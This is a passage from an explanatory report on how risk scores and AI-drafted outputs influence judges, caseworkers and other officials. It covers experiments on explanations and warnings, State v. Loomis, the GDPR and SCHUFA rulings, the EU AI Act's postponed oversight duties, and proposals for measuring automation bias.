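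Better feedback can improve predictions, but it can't settle a disagreement about what the decision is for. Virginia's judges spared young offenders with high risk scores, apparently because they thought youth called for mercy, and counting later convictions can't show whether that view was wrong. The bail studies could judge decisions by misconduct because judges were legally supposed to consider little else. Most sentencing and welfare decisions have several aims, so an override that looks like a mistake when measured against one aim may serve another.

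## Do explanations and warnings help officials judge an output for themselves?

Most explanations and warnings that researchers have tested did little to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Explanations often made people more confident or more willing to agree with the output. The ones that did help people judge outputs were mostly explanations that pointed to something people could check. Few of these experiments involved officials.

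### Three kinds of information

An agency can tell an official how a system works in general, why it gave this output, or how likely the output is to be wrong. The 21-year-old defendant had a PSA score of 6 for new arrests. If the old jail sentence in the record belonged to someone else with the same name, the score would be 5 without it.

The published points table is general information. It shows that a jail sentence adds 2 points, but knowing this helps a judge only if she already doubts the record. The table would help her more if she knew something relevant that it leaves out.

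A note that the jail sentence supplied 2 of this defendant's 9 points is a case-specific explanation. The judge can check that fact and ask the defendant about it. But the note helps only if it describes the calculation truthfully and she does the checking.

Information about uncertainty helps only if it differs between cases. A statement that the instrument often ranks people wrongly applies equally to every defendant, so a judge can't use it to decide which scores to reject. A warning that appeared mainly beside wrong scores would help her decide which scores to examine more closely.

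### Why more agreement can mislead

Let p be the share of outputs that are right, R the share of right outputs that officials accept, and W the share of wrong outputs they accept. For yes-or-no decisions:

Agreement rate = pR + (1 − p)W

Correct decisions = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)

The difference R − W measures how well officials tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is zero for an official who accepts every output. In this invented example, the tool is right 80 per cent of the time.

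| | Right outputs accepted (R) | Wrong outputs accepted (W) | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 10% | 66% | 82% |

The persuasive explanation raises both R and W by 20 points. Officials make more correct decisions only because they defer more to a fairly good tool, and they would also be right 80 per cent of the time if they always copied it. The informative explanation hardly changes how often officials agree with the tool, but they now catch nine in ten of its mistakes.

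A study that showed people only right outputs could not measure how they respond to wrong ones, and would conclude that the more persuasive explanation was better. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience but hardly helped them recognise bad advice. Among this group, 76.7 per cent switched when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3 per cent switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

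Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation made them significantly more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they would have done much better by copying its answers. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judging bias in news articles became more confident even when the AI's label differed from the reference label.

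Explanations can fail to help officials judge an output because they usually give reasons for it and none against it. Reading them also takes attention away from the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that people looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were supposed to assess. They liked the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or fewer recommendations.

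Explanations may also be more persuasive when they support a rejection. According to the trade publication iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people evaluating ideas followed a language model's advice more when it came with a narrative explanation, especially when the advice was to reject an idea. Some of that advice was wrong. If the reasons given in drafted benefit refusals have the same effect, they could make a wrongful refusal harder for officials to notice.

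Understanding a system can also make people reject too many of its suggestions. The business school MIT Sloan describes a company whose product allocators accepted fewer suggestions from a model with explicit rules than from one they couldn't interpret. When the model with explicit rules surprised them, they looked for faults in its reasoning and were too confident that they could find them. The child protection workers in Douglas County did something similar when they explained away scores they disliked.

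### Explanations that people can check

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that experts did better when they saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an AI's output. An expert can look at a marked area and see whether anything is wrong there. A caseworker deciding whether a parent is dangerous can check a date or a past report, but she can't check the danger itself by looking at an image.

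*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants received documents and an AI's verdict on a claim, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was sometimes wrong, and its stated certainty varied. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw which pieces of evidence made the AI more or less certain, and the rest saw no explanation. Those who saw an explanation could compare it with the documents.

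*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports mixed results. Participants followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, and rated both kinds of explanation as more useful than no explanation. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But the two kinds did not differ in the ways the researchers had expected.

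The best-known experiment on government decisions, *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020), gave participants 30 applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands to grant or refuse. Some participants had no help, some saw a machine-learning suggestion with an estimate of its certainty, and some saw a suggestion from a rule-based system whose rules and data they could inspect. The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

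| | No suggestion | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Experienced participants | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |

Half of the suggestions were wrong, so participants could not improve their scores just by deferring more. The combined averages imply that R − W was about 64 points with machine learning and 72 with visible rules. This is some evidence that people judge suggestions better when they can see the reasoning, but the two systems also differed in other ways, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

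Janssen and colleagues conclude that explanations combined with experience help people detect errors. The experienced group made more correct decisions, but it also did so when it received no suggestions. Visible rules added 3.1 correct decisions in the inexperienced group and 2.1 in the experienced group, and the difference was not significant. Most participants were master's students, and the "experienced" ones were those who had applied for Dutch residence themselves. Real tools are also rarely wrong half the time, and an official who meets one mistake in fifty cases has less reason to keep checking for them.

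Explanations have had little effect in the few tests with actual officials. Selten and colleagues ran an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers and gave some of them a reason for the recommended location. In the robbery scenario, the reason was that robbers often flee by the motorway, which the officers already knew. Officers trusted explained recommendations about 0.13 points more on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether explanations improved the officers' judgement.

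Eight sitting American state judges tried a pretrial tool with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the tool's output would change if a fact about the defendant were different. The judges at first mistook these hypothetical changes for real ones. Once they understood the explanations, they ignored them, and their decisions did not change.

### The warning that Wisconsin requires

Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows judges to use machine advice only if it comes with warnings about its limits. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants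 also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

Using simpler language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were. Participants followed the advice less when they saw strong graphical warnings, received feedback and had an incentive to be accurate. But this made their judgments worse, because they were more likely to reject the advice when it was closer to the truth.

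A general warning can do harm even if it increases doubt about right and wrong outputs equally. In the invented example above, a warning that lowered R from 70 to 50 per cent and W from 40 to 20 per cent would make officials look more independent but reduce their correct decisions from 68 to 56 per cent.

The participants were not judges. Judges might take a court's warning more seriously, but they might also stop reading it if they see the same paragraph on every report.

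A warning might help more if it said which way a tool tends to err. An official who knows that a tool overstates the risk for one group can correct for this when a member of that group gets a high score. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made parole decisions fairer in an online experiment. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the size and direction of the bias, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the results apply to real systems.

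### Two scores for the same applicant

Officials are rarely warned that two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores. When the scores differ, the one the official sees depends on an arbitrary choice by whoever built or bought the system.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether such choices affected admissions at a selective American university in 2022. The admissions officers were experienced professionals with discretion and a heavy workload, though they did not work in a court or a public agency. Two models, trained on slightly different past data, scored each of 19,545 applications from 1 to 10 for the chance of admission. Their scores differed for 73 per cent of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw.

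Where the scores differed, the university admitted 4.4 per cent of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). But the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, which would mean about a quarter more offers, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

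Nearly half of the disagreements were by only one step on the scale. If officers relied on the score, larger gaps should have had larger effects, but they did not follow this pattern. (The paper's breakdown by size of gap has the wrong sign in half its rows. With the signs corrected, the higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 points when the gap was three steps and lowered them by about 4.3 points when it was five.)

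Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. They call the scores "consequential inputs" because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. But the models were trained to predict the university's decisions, so this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores. Officers saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment doesn't show how seeing a score affected their decisions.

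The result shows that experienced people with a full file can avoid passing on a model's arbitrary choices. It may not apply to a bail judge who has only two paragraphs from the police and a recommendation to detain. The university also presented its score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no score triggered a decision. The method should be easier to apply in courts than the result, because a court could randomly choose between two instruments it considered equally good without showing judges a score it believed to be worse.

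### Changing how officials decide

Agencies could instead change the conditions in which officials use an output, for example by having them write down their own decision first. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, had lay people predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a machine's prediction and let them answer again. The advice had only a small effect, mainly making people more likely to predict that the defendant would not reoffend.

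People may also hold on to a first answer when they shouldn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. Deciding first could therefore make an official less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. Neither result isolates the effect of deciding first, which would require comparing people who did so with similar people who saw the advice immediately.

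Officials who expect to account for their decisions might check outputs more carefully, but this depends largely on what they must account for. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. When others could see how much they relied on the AI, their reliance fell by about 14 per cent. These workers seem to have worried about how using AI would look, which is different from having to defend a decision to a court or a claimant.

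Rewards can also push people towards agreement. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants became more responsive to the machine's advice when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions or for avoiding a particular kind of mistake. An agency that rates caseworkers by how often they accept recommendations would probably get more acceptance, whether or not the recommendations were good.

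Lower workloads could plausibly help, since checking a file takes time, but the evidence is indirect. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 laboratory study by Rastogi and colleagues as evidence that people under time pressure anchor on an algorithm's output. The admissions officers in their own study were also under time pressure but did not clearly anchor on the output. A proper test would give some officials fewer cases and see whether they rejected more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones.

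There is little evidence about training either. Janssen and colleagues recommend it but did not test it.

Teaching officials about AI could make them overconfident. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) studied human resources managers who used a system that recommends job candidates. Managers who knew more about AI were more likely to feel that explanations helped, but their objective understanding was lower. Explanations that restated the model's criteria in ordinary language didn't help managers at any level of AI knowledge. The study compared managers who already differed in what they knew, so it doesn't show how training would affect them.

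Officials could also practise on old cases that include the tool's mistakes and learn the outcome after each one. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, such feedback did not make participants more likely to follow the machine's advice, even though the machine was slightly more accurate on average than real judges. An agency would care more about whether practice helped officials recognise the cases in which the tool was wrong.

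## What does the law require of the official who decides?

The law generally lets officials consult a score as long as they still decide the case themselves. This requirement is hard to enforce because the file can look the same whether the official thought about the case or simply signed the decision. Many of the rules also rely on a human reviewer to protect the person affected, but the evidence that reviewers do so is mixed.

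### Policies that are too rigid

English judges developed a rule for a similar problem long before officials had computers. When Parliament gives an official a choice, she may follow a general policy but must stay willing to make exceptions. If she refuses to consider any exceptions, she "fetters" her discretion, and a court can overturn her decision.

In *British Oxygen* (1971), a leading case, a ministry had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. It lost because the ministry had been prepared to listen to its arguments. An authority can therefore lawfully turn down every applicant under a policy, provided it is prepared to listen to them.

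*Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (Oswald, 2018) applies the rule to algorithms. A public body whose staff follow a tool unthinkingly may be fettering its discretion. If another organisation built or runs the tool, the body may also be delegating its power unlawfully. English courts have objected when a minister acted as a "rubber stamp" for someone else's advice.

A high rate of agreement with the recommendations wouldn't prove that either had happened, since the officials might have reached the same decisions on their own. A court would ask whether a claimant with an unusual argument could have changed the result. A manual that told staff always to accept the recommendation would be strong evidence that she couldn't. A rule that staff need a supervisor's permission to depart from a recommendation, like the one for Dutch food inspectors, is more ambiguous, because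 the supervisor works for the same authority and may be willing to listen.

A score can also measure something different from what the law requires the official to decide. Oswald gives the example of an English custody officer, who may detain someone after charge if there are reasonable grounds to believe that detention is necessary to prevent an offence. A score can estimate whether the person will commit an offence, but not whether detention is necessary, since a relative's support or a treatment place might be enough to prevent one. An officer who detains everyone with a high score skips part of the legal test, even if every score is accurate.

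### *State v. Loomis*

American courts have approached the same problem through due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

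Loomis argued that the judge should not have considered the score at all. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so he couldn't check whether the court was sentencing him on accurate information. He also objected that the score described a group of people, when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge, and he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them. The score was one piece of information among several, so it could help the judge tailor the sentence to Loomis. Taking sex into account made predictions more accurate for both men and women, and Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing.

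The first of these answers is the weakest. Loomis could have corrected an error in the number of his arrests, but he couldn't have argued that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight, because nobody in the courtroom knew how much it gave them.

The court limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

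In Wisconsin, any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now include written warnings for the judge. The warnings state that the method is a trade secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. They also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on the state's population, and that its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

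These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised in the community, but not when deciding whether to send the offender to prison. For many offenders these are nearly the same question, because prison is the alternative to supervision. The court also approved using low scores to divert people from prison. Virginia adopted its score only for that purpose, yet its judges seem to have become harsher towards offenders who were not recommended for diversion.

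It is hard to check whether a judge has met the requirement of independent reasons, because nobody can observe what the judge would have done in a single case without the score. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. But a judge whose sentence is under challenge is not the best person to make that estimate.

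The judge also said that the score "reinforced" what he had concluded from Loomis's history and the crime. But COMPAS is based largely on criminal history, as the court noted, so the judge may have counted the same convictions twice and mistaken the repetition for corroboration.

Two of the justices who agreed with the result had doubts about the opinion. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The two words have clearly different definitions, but the distinction is much less clear in a judge's actual reasoning. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

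Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect due process. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) objects more broadly that human supervision can't make up for an unfit tool. It accepts that officials can fairly use facts about groups, as doctors did in the pandemic when they gave ventilators to the patients most likely to survive. But it argues that a judge who doesn't know the reasons behind a score can't give it the right weight.

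This goes a little too far, because a good track record can justify some trust in a forecast one can't explain. But a judge can't learn from a track record which facts the score already includes, and without knowing that, she can't avoid counting them twice.

### When does a score count as the decision?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and laws that authorise it with suitable safeguards. A separate directive has a similar rule for police and criminal justice.

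European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have long said that these can include decisions a human formally makes, even though the word "solely" seems to exclude them. In their view, a token human doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have owed her the protections of Article 22, since the agency would have made no decision and the bank didn't know how the agency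 had reached the score.

The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A good score didn't guarantee a loan, so lenders followed the score mainly when it was poor. An overall agreement rate can hide this kind of pattern. The American immigration officers showed it too, resisting their tool only when it recommended release.

Suppose a European benefits office appears to act like the bank, refusing 970 of every 1,000 claims that a contractor's software scores as probable fraud. If officials who couldn't see the score would have refused 960 of the same claims, the office would hardly be drawing on the score. If they would have refused only 400, the score would account for a net 570 refusals.

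Few offices have such figures, so a court would have to rely on other evidence. It could ask how long officials spent on each claim, whether they opened the file, and whether they had the power to approve a claim with a bad score. The reasons for the 30 approvals would be especially useful in judging whether officials checked the other claims. They probably did if they approved the 30 because they had found a payslip or phoned an employer, but probably didn't if all 30 came from a single week when the software was faulty. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so an office without such records would be in a weak position.

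How the ruling applies is less clear when one agency both computes the score and decides the case. The gap that worried the court is smaller there, because the person can take all her questions to the same agency. The main question would then be whether the agency's official contributed anything to the decision.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may make most such decisions if they inform the person, let her comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

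When an organisation judges whether human involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account. A migrant whose caseworker accepted an IPIC recommendation with one click would therefore argue mainly that the caseworker's involvement wasn't meaningful.

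### What explanation does the person get?

People subject to automated decisions under Article 22 can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk.

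The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the agency had used and how, in a form she could understand. The agency might meet this requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result, but not by just giving her a complicated formula. If the agency claimed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it would have to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

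Loomis would have done better under this rule. The company could still have kept its formula from the public, but a judge or regulator could have examined it, and Loomis might have learned whether two fewer arrests would have lowered his score. The American judges who tried such explanations ended up ignoring them, but a defendant has a stronger reason to use one because he is looking for a mistake.

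### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the official. It treats many systems as high-risk if public bodies use them in policing, migration, welfare or the courts. Under Article 14, the makers of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any given case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. Article 26 requires an agency that uses such a system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

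Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly and adversely affects them. The agency must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when an official, rather than the system, made the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions.

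Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for these systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, postponed them.

| Date | What applies to the systems that public officials use |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86 and most of the Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for new or significantly changed systems |
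| 2 August 2030 | The Act's requirements for older systems intended for public authorities, even if unchanged |

The official reason, given in the preamble to the same law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national supervisory bodies weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

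The new law didn't amend or postpone Article 86, so people have formally had the right to an explanation since August 2026, but few may be able to use it. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those doesn't apply until December 2027. The Act also doesn't bind operators of older high-risk systems unless they change them significantly, except that public authorities must comply by 2030. On a strict reading, a claimant assessed by an old system might have to wait until 2030 for an explanation. A court could read the text more generously, since lawmakers could easily have said so if they wanted to delay Article 86.

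Agencies that adopt a system early also get more time to comply. An agency that starts using a system in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged has until August 2030, while one that starts a month later must comply at once.

Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. This is fair for Article 14, because its wording is the same and only the date has moved. But the law did weaken a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" this knowledge, but needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

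The Act also has a gap that will remain after all its provisions take effect. It covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it excludes sets of rules written by hand, however closely officials follow them.

### Can an official give honest reasons?

Under English law, public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but courts often require reasons when a decision affects something as important as a person's liberty. Oswald quotes Lord Brown, who said in a 2004 case that reasons must be "intelligible" and "adequate", and must leave no substantial doubt about whether the official made a legal error. In an earlier case, the courts required a minister who set prison terms to show "how his mind is working". Oswald expects the same standard to apply to an official who uses an algorithm.

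Whether a caseworker can honestly meet the duty to give reasons depends on how the score affected her decision. If she had already decided to refuse a claim because there was too little medical evidence, she can give that reason and add that the score was consistent with the refusal.

If the score tipped a close case, the official can honestly write that the evidence was evenly balanced and that she gave weight to a tool that usually ranks such claims correctly. But the claimant learns almost nothing about his own claim from this, and he can't rebut it unless he knows what raised the score. Oswald suggests that the right to be heard may require officials to disclose the most important factors before they decide, while the person can still answer them.

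The hardest case is a caseworker who sees a high score, reads the file more suspiciously because of it, and refuses the claim, citing a discrepancy she would otherwise have overlooked or forgiven. Her reason is true, she believes it, and a court reviewing the file would find it adequate. But it is not the whole explanation, because another claimant with the same discrepancy and a low score would have been paid. Decisions drafted for an official raise the same problem, since she may sincerely agree with reasons she would never have thought of herself.

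Oswald acknowledges that people's stated reasons were incomplete long before algorithms, and that appeals and judicial review exist partly to address this. But a court looks at one file at a time, and it would need many files, with their scores, to discover that officials forgive discrepancies only when the score is low. If officials recorded whether they disagreed with the output and, if they followed it, why, as Oswald suggests, someone would at least have the material to look for such patterns.

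### Does a human reviewer protect anyone?

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they don't reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes and often make its predictions worse when they step in. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad tool and to blame the reviewer when the tool fails.

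The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system that discriminated by gender and others got one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, although the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

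The participants weren't public officials, and no real jobs or loans were at stake. But the result probably holds outside the experiment too, because discrimination is very hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to reject one woman may be reasonable. The bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations for men and women, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time never does. Better training wouldn't change this, but an auditor with the whole dataset could find the bias in an afternoon.

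Defenders of human review reply that most of the failures occur because the review is badly set up. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer can be effective if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over her own decisions, and the right intentions. Many reviewers lack at least one of these. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims, for example, didn't know why the model had selected those claims.

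Some field evidence supports this reply. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who had the family's correct records, often resisted scores that were too low. But the power to override isn't enough without good information, as most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city showed. Article 14 would give officials like these the power to override and some help in understanding the tool, but not better information about the case.

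Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public could object. This would be slow and expensive, and a small county could hardly run its own trial. But it would stop agencies from treating a safeguard as effective just because a court or legislature requires it. Wisconsin's warnings would probably have failed such a test, since they left lay people's bail decisions unchanged in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment.

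## What remains unmeasured, and which behavioural methods could measure it?

There is still little good evidence on how algorithmic outputs affect officials who have used them for years, or judges outside the United States. Researchers also know little about whether outputs change officials' reasons when their decisions stay the same, or about what happens when the output is a drafted text instead of a score. These questions belong to behavioural public administration, which studies officials and citizens using the theories and experimental methods of psychology. If agencies had to show that their human oversight works, as Green proposes, they would need these methods.

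### The 2024 agenda

In a 2024 research agenda for the field, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked which biases algorithms produce in officials, under what conditions, and what reduces them. They concentrated on automation bias and selective adherence.

They expected officials to rely on outputs most when a decision is complex, ambiguous and morally difficult, because a computed answer puts some distance between the official and an unpleasant choice. They also expected officials to defer more if they believe that computers predict better than people, or if they have long used a system that performs well. But they thought trust might grow more slowly in government than in aviation, because officials often learn late, or never, whether an output was right.

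The agenda lists three possible remedies. Agencies could reduce workloads, since people seem to defer partly to save effort. They could tell officials before a decision that they may have to justify it, because people who expect questions tend to criticise their own reasoning in advance. Or they could train officials to recognise the biases, although psychologists' results on training are mixed.

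### What later studies have added

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called for field experiments, and researchers have since run several. The trials in Utah, Colorado and Northampton County leave little doubt that algorithmic outputs change some real decisions. Researchers have also begun to study officials outside American courts, especially in employment and tax offices.

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report an experiment with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The data date from October 2013 to February 2014. Each caseworker predicted how long a new job seeker would be out of work. An algorithm also made a prediction, which the caseworker saw in a random half of the cases. The canton hoped that caseworkers would do more for people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, they held more early follow-up meetings with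 people for whom the algorithm predicted short unemployment, and these people found work faster.

Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were avoiding blame. If the algorithm predicts that someone will find work within three months and she is still unemployed after six, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. In the cases without a prediction, caseworkers did not hold more meetings with people they themselves expected to find work soon, so they weren't just favouring easy cases. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions. Also, only one of four measures of the caseworkers' behaviour changed. But if the explanation is right, a prediction can put pressure on caseworkers without recommending anything, even when it has very little predictive value. The algorithm's predictions explained less than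 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, and the caseworkers' own predictions explained 3.3 per cent.

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's employment service in 2022, using the method that Angelova and colleagues developed for bail judges. About 20 per cent of the caseworkers did better than the algorithm at identifying people who would find work without a support programme, a result similar to that for bail judges. The caseworkers may have had a different aim, though, such as giving places to the people who would benefit most.

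*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) varied how far property tax valuations in Senegal relied on officials, and compared the results with valuations by real estate assessors. Valuations made entirely by rule were more accurate than those that combined rules with officials' judgement, because officials knew too little about property values.

Officials can also resist an algorithm by not acting on its recommendations. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues used a risk score to select half of Senegal's annual tax audits, while inspectors selected the rest. In the World Bank version of the paper, the audits selected by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors. The score's audits also uncovered 47 per cent less evasion, so the inspectors may have had good reason to neglect them.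 An agreement rate based only on completed audits would miss this resistance.

Researchers have made less progress on the agenda's questions about conditions and remedies. They have tested the remedies mainly on lay people, if at all. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* still lists automation bias and selective adherence among the risks that need more research.

### What nobody has measured well

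Most experiments last a few minutes, and the longer trials report averages over the whole period. Virginia's judges seemed to use their risk score less over time, but a court's average can also change when judges retire. To learn whether individual officials become more dependent on a tool, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and keep hiding the output in a small random share of their cases. A0 is the rate at which officials agree with the output when they can't see it. If it rose steadily, they might be learning to reason as the tool does. Researchers would also need to track similar offices without the tool, because a change in the law could also raise A0.

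Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the research on judges is still overwhelmingly American. Career judges elsewhere may worry less about newspapers and more about what senior judges think of them, so the results on blame may not apply to them.

Changes in officials' reasons are hard to detect because the decision does not show them. Grimon and Mills have come closest in a field trial, by analysing team notes, and they found small changes in the wording.

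The newest gap is the effect of AI-drafted text on officials' decisions. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, describes how American state and local agencies use tools for transcription, summaries and eligibility decisions, and warns that these tools can increase workloads and erode institutional knowledge. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* argues that agencies should require such tools to keep human discretion central. Neither paper measures how often a caseworker would have decided differently without the drafted text.

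An experiment could test how much a summary replaces officials' own reading by using old files in which a single fact settles the case. All officials would get the full file. Some would also get a summary that includes the fact, and others a summary that omits it. The measure would be the share of officials who find the fact when the summary omits it.

### Experiments with invented cases

In a vignette experiment, researchers give people short invented cases and vary one detail at random, such as the claimant's surname or the score. In a conjoint experiment, they vary many details at once so they can estimate how much each one affects people's decisions.

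Conjoint experiments are probably the best way to detect whether seeing a score changes officials' reasons for a decision. For example, without a score, a missing payslip might make officials 20 percentage points more likely to refuse a claim, and a history of late forms might make them 5 points more likely. With a score, the figures might be 8 and 17. Officials might refuse the same number of claims either way, but for different reasons. However, these experiments only show what officials would do with a handful of facts and nothing at stake.

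*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's parole recommendations. But to identify the bias, an experiment needs some wrong recommendations and a group that sees no recommendation.

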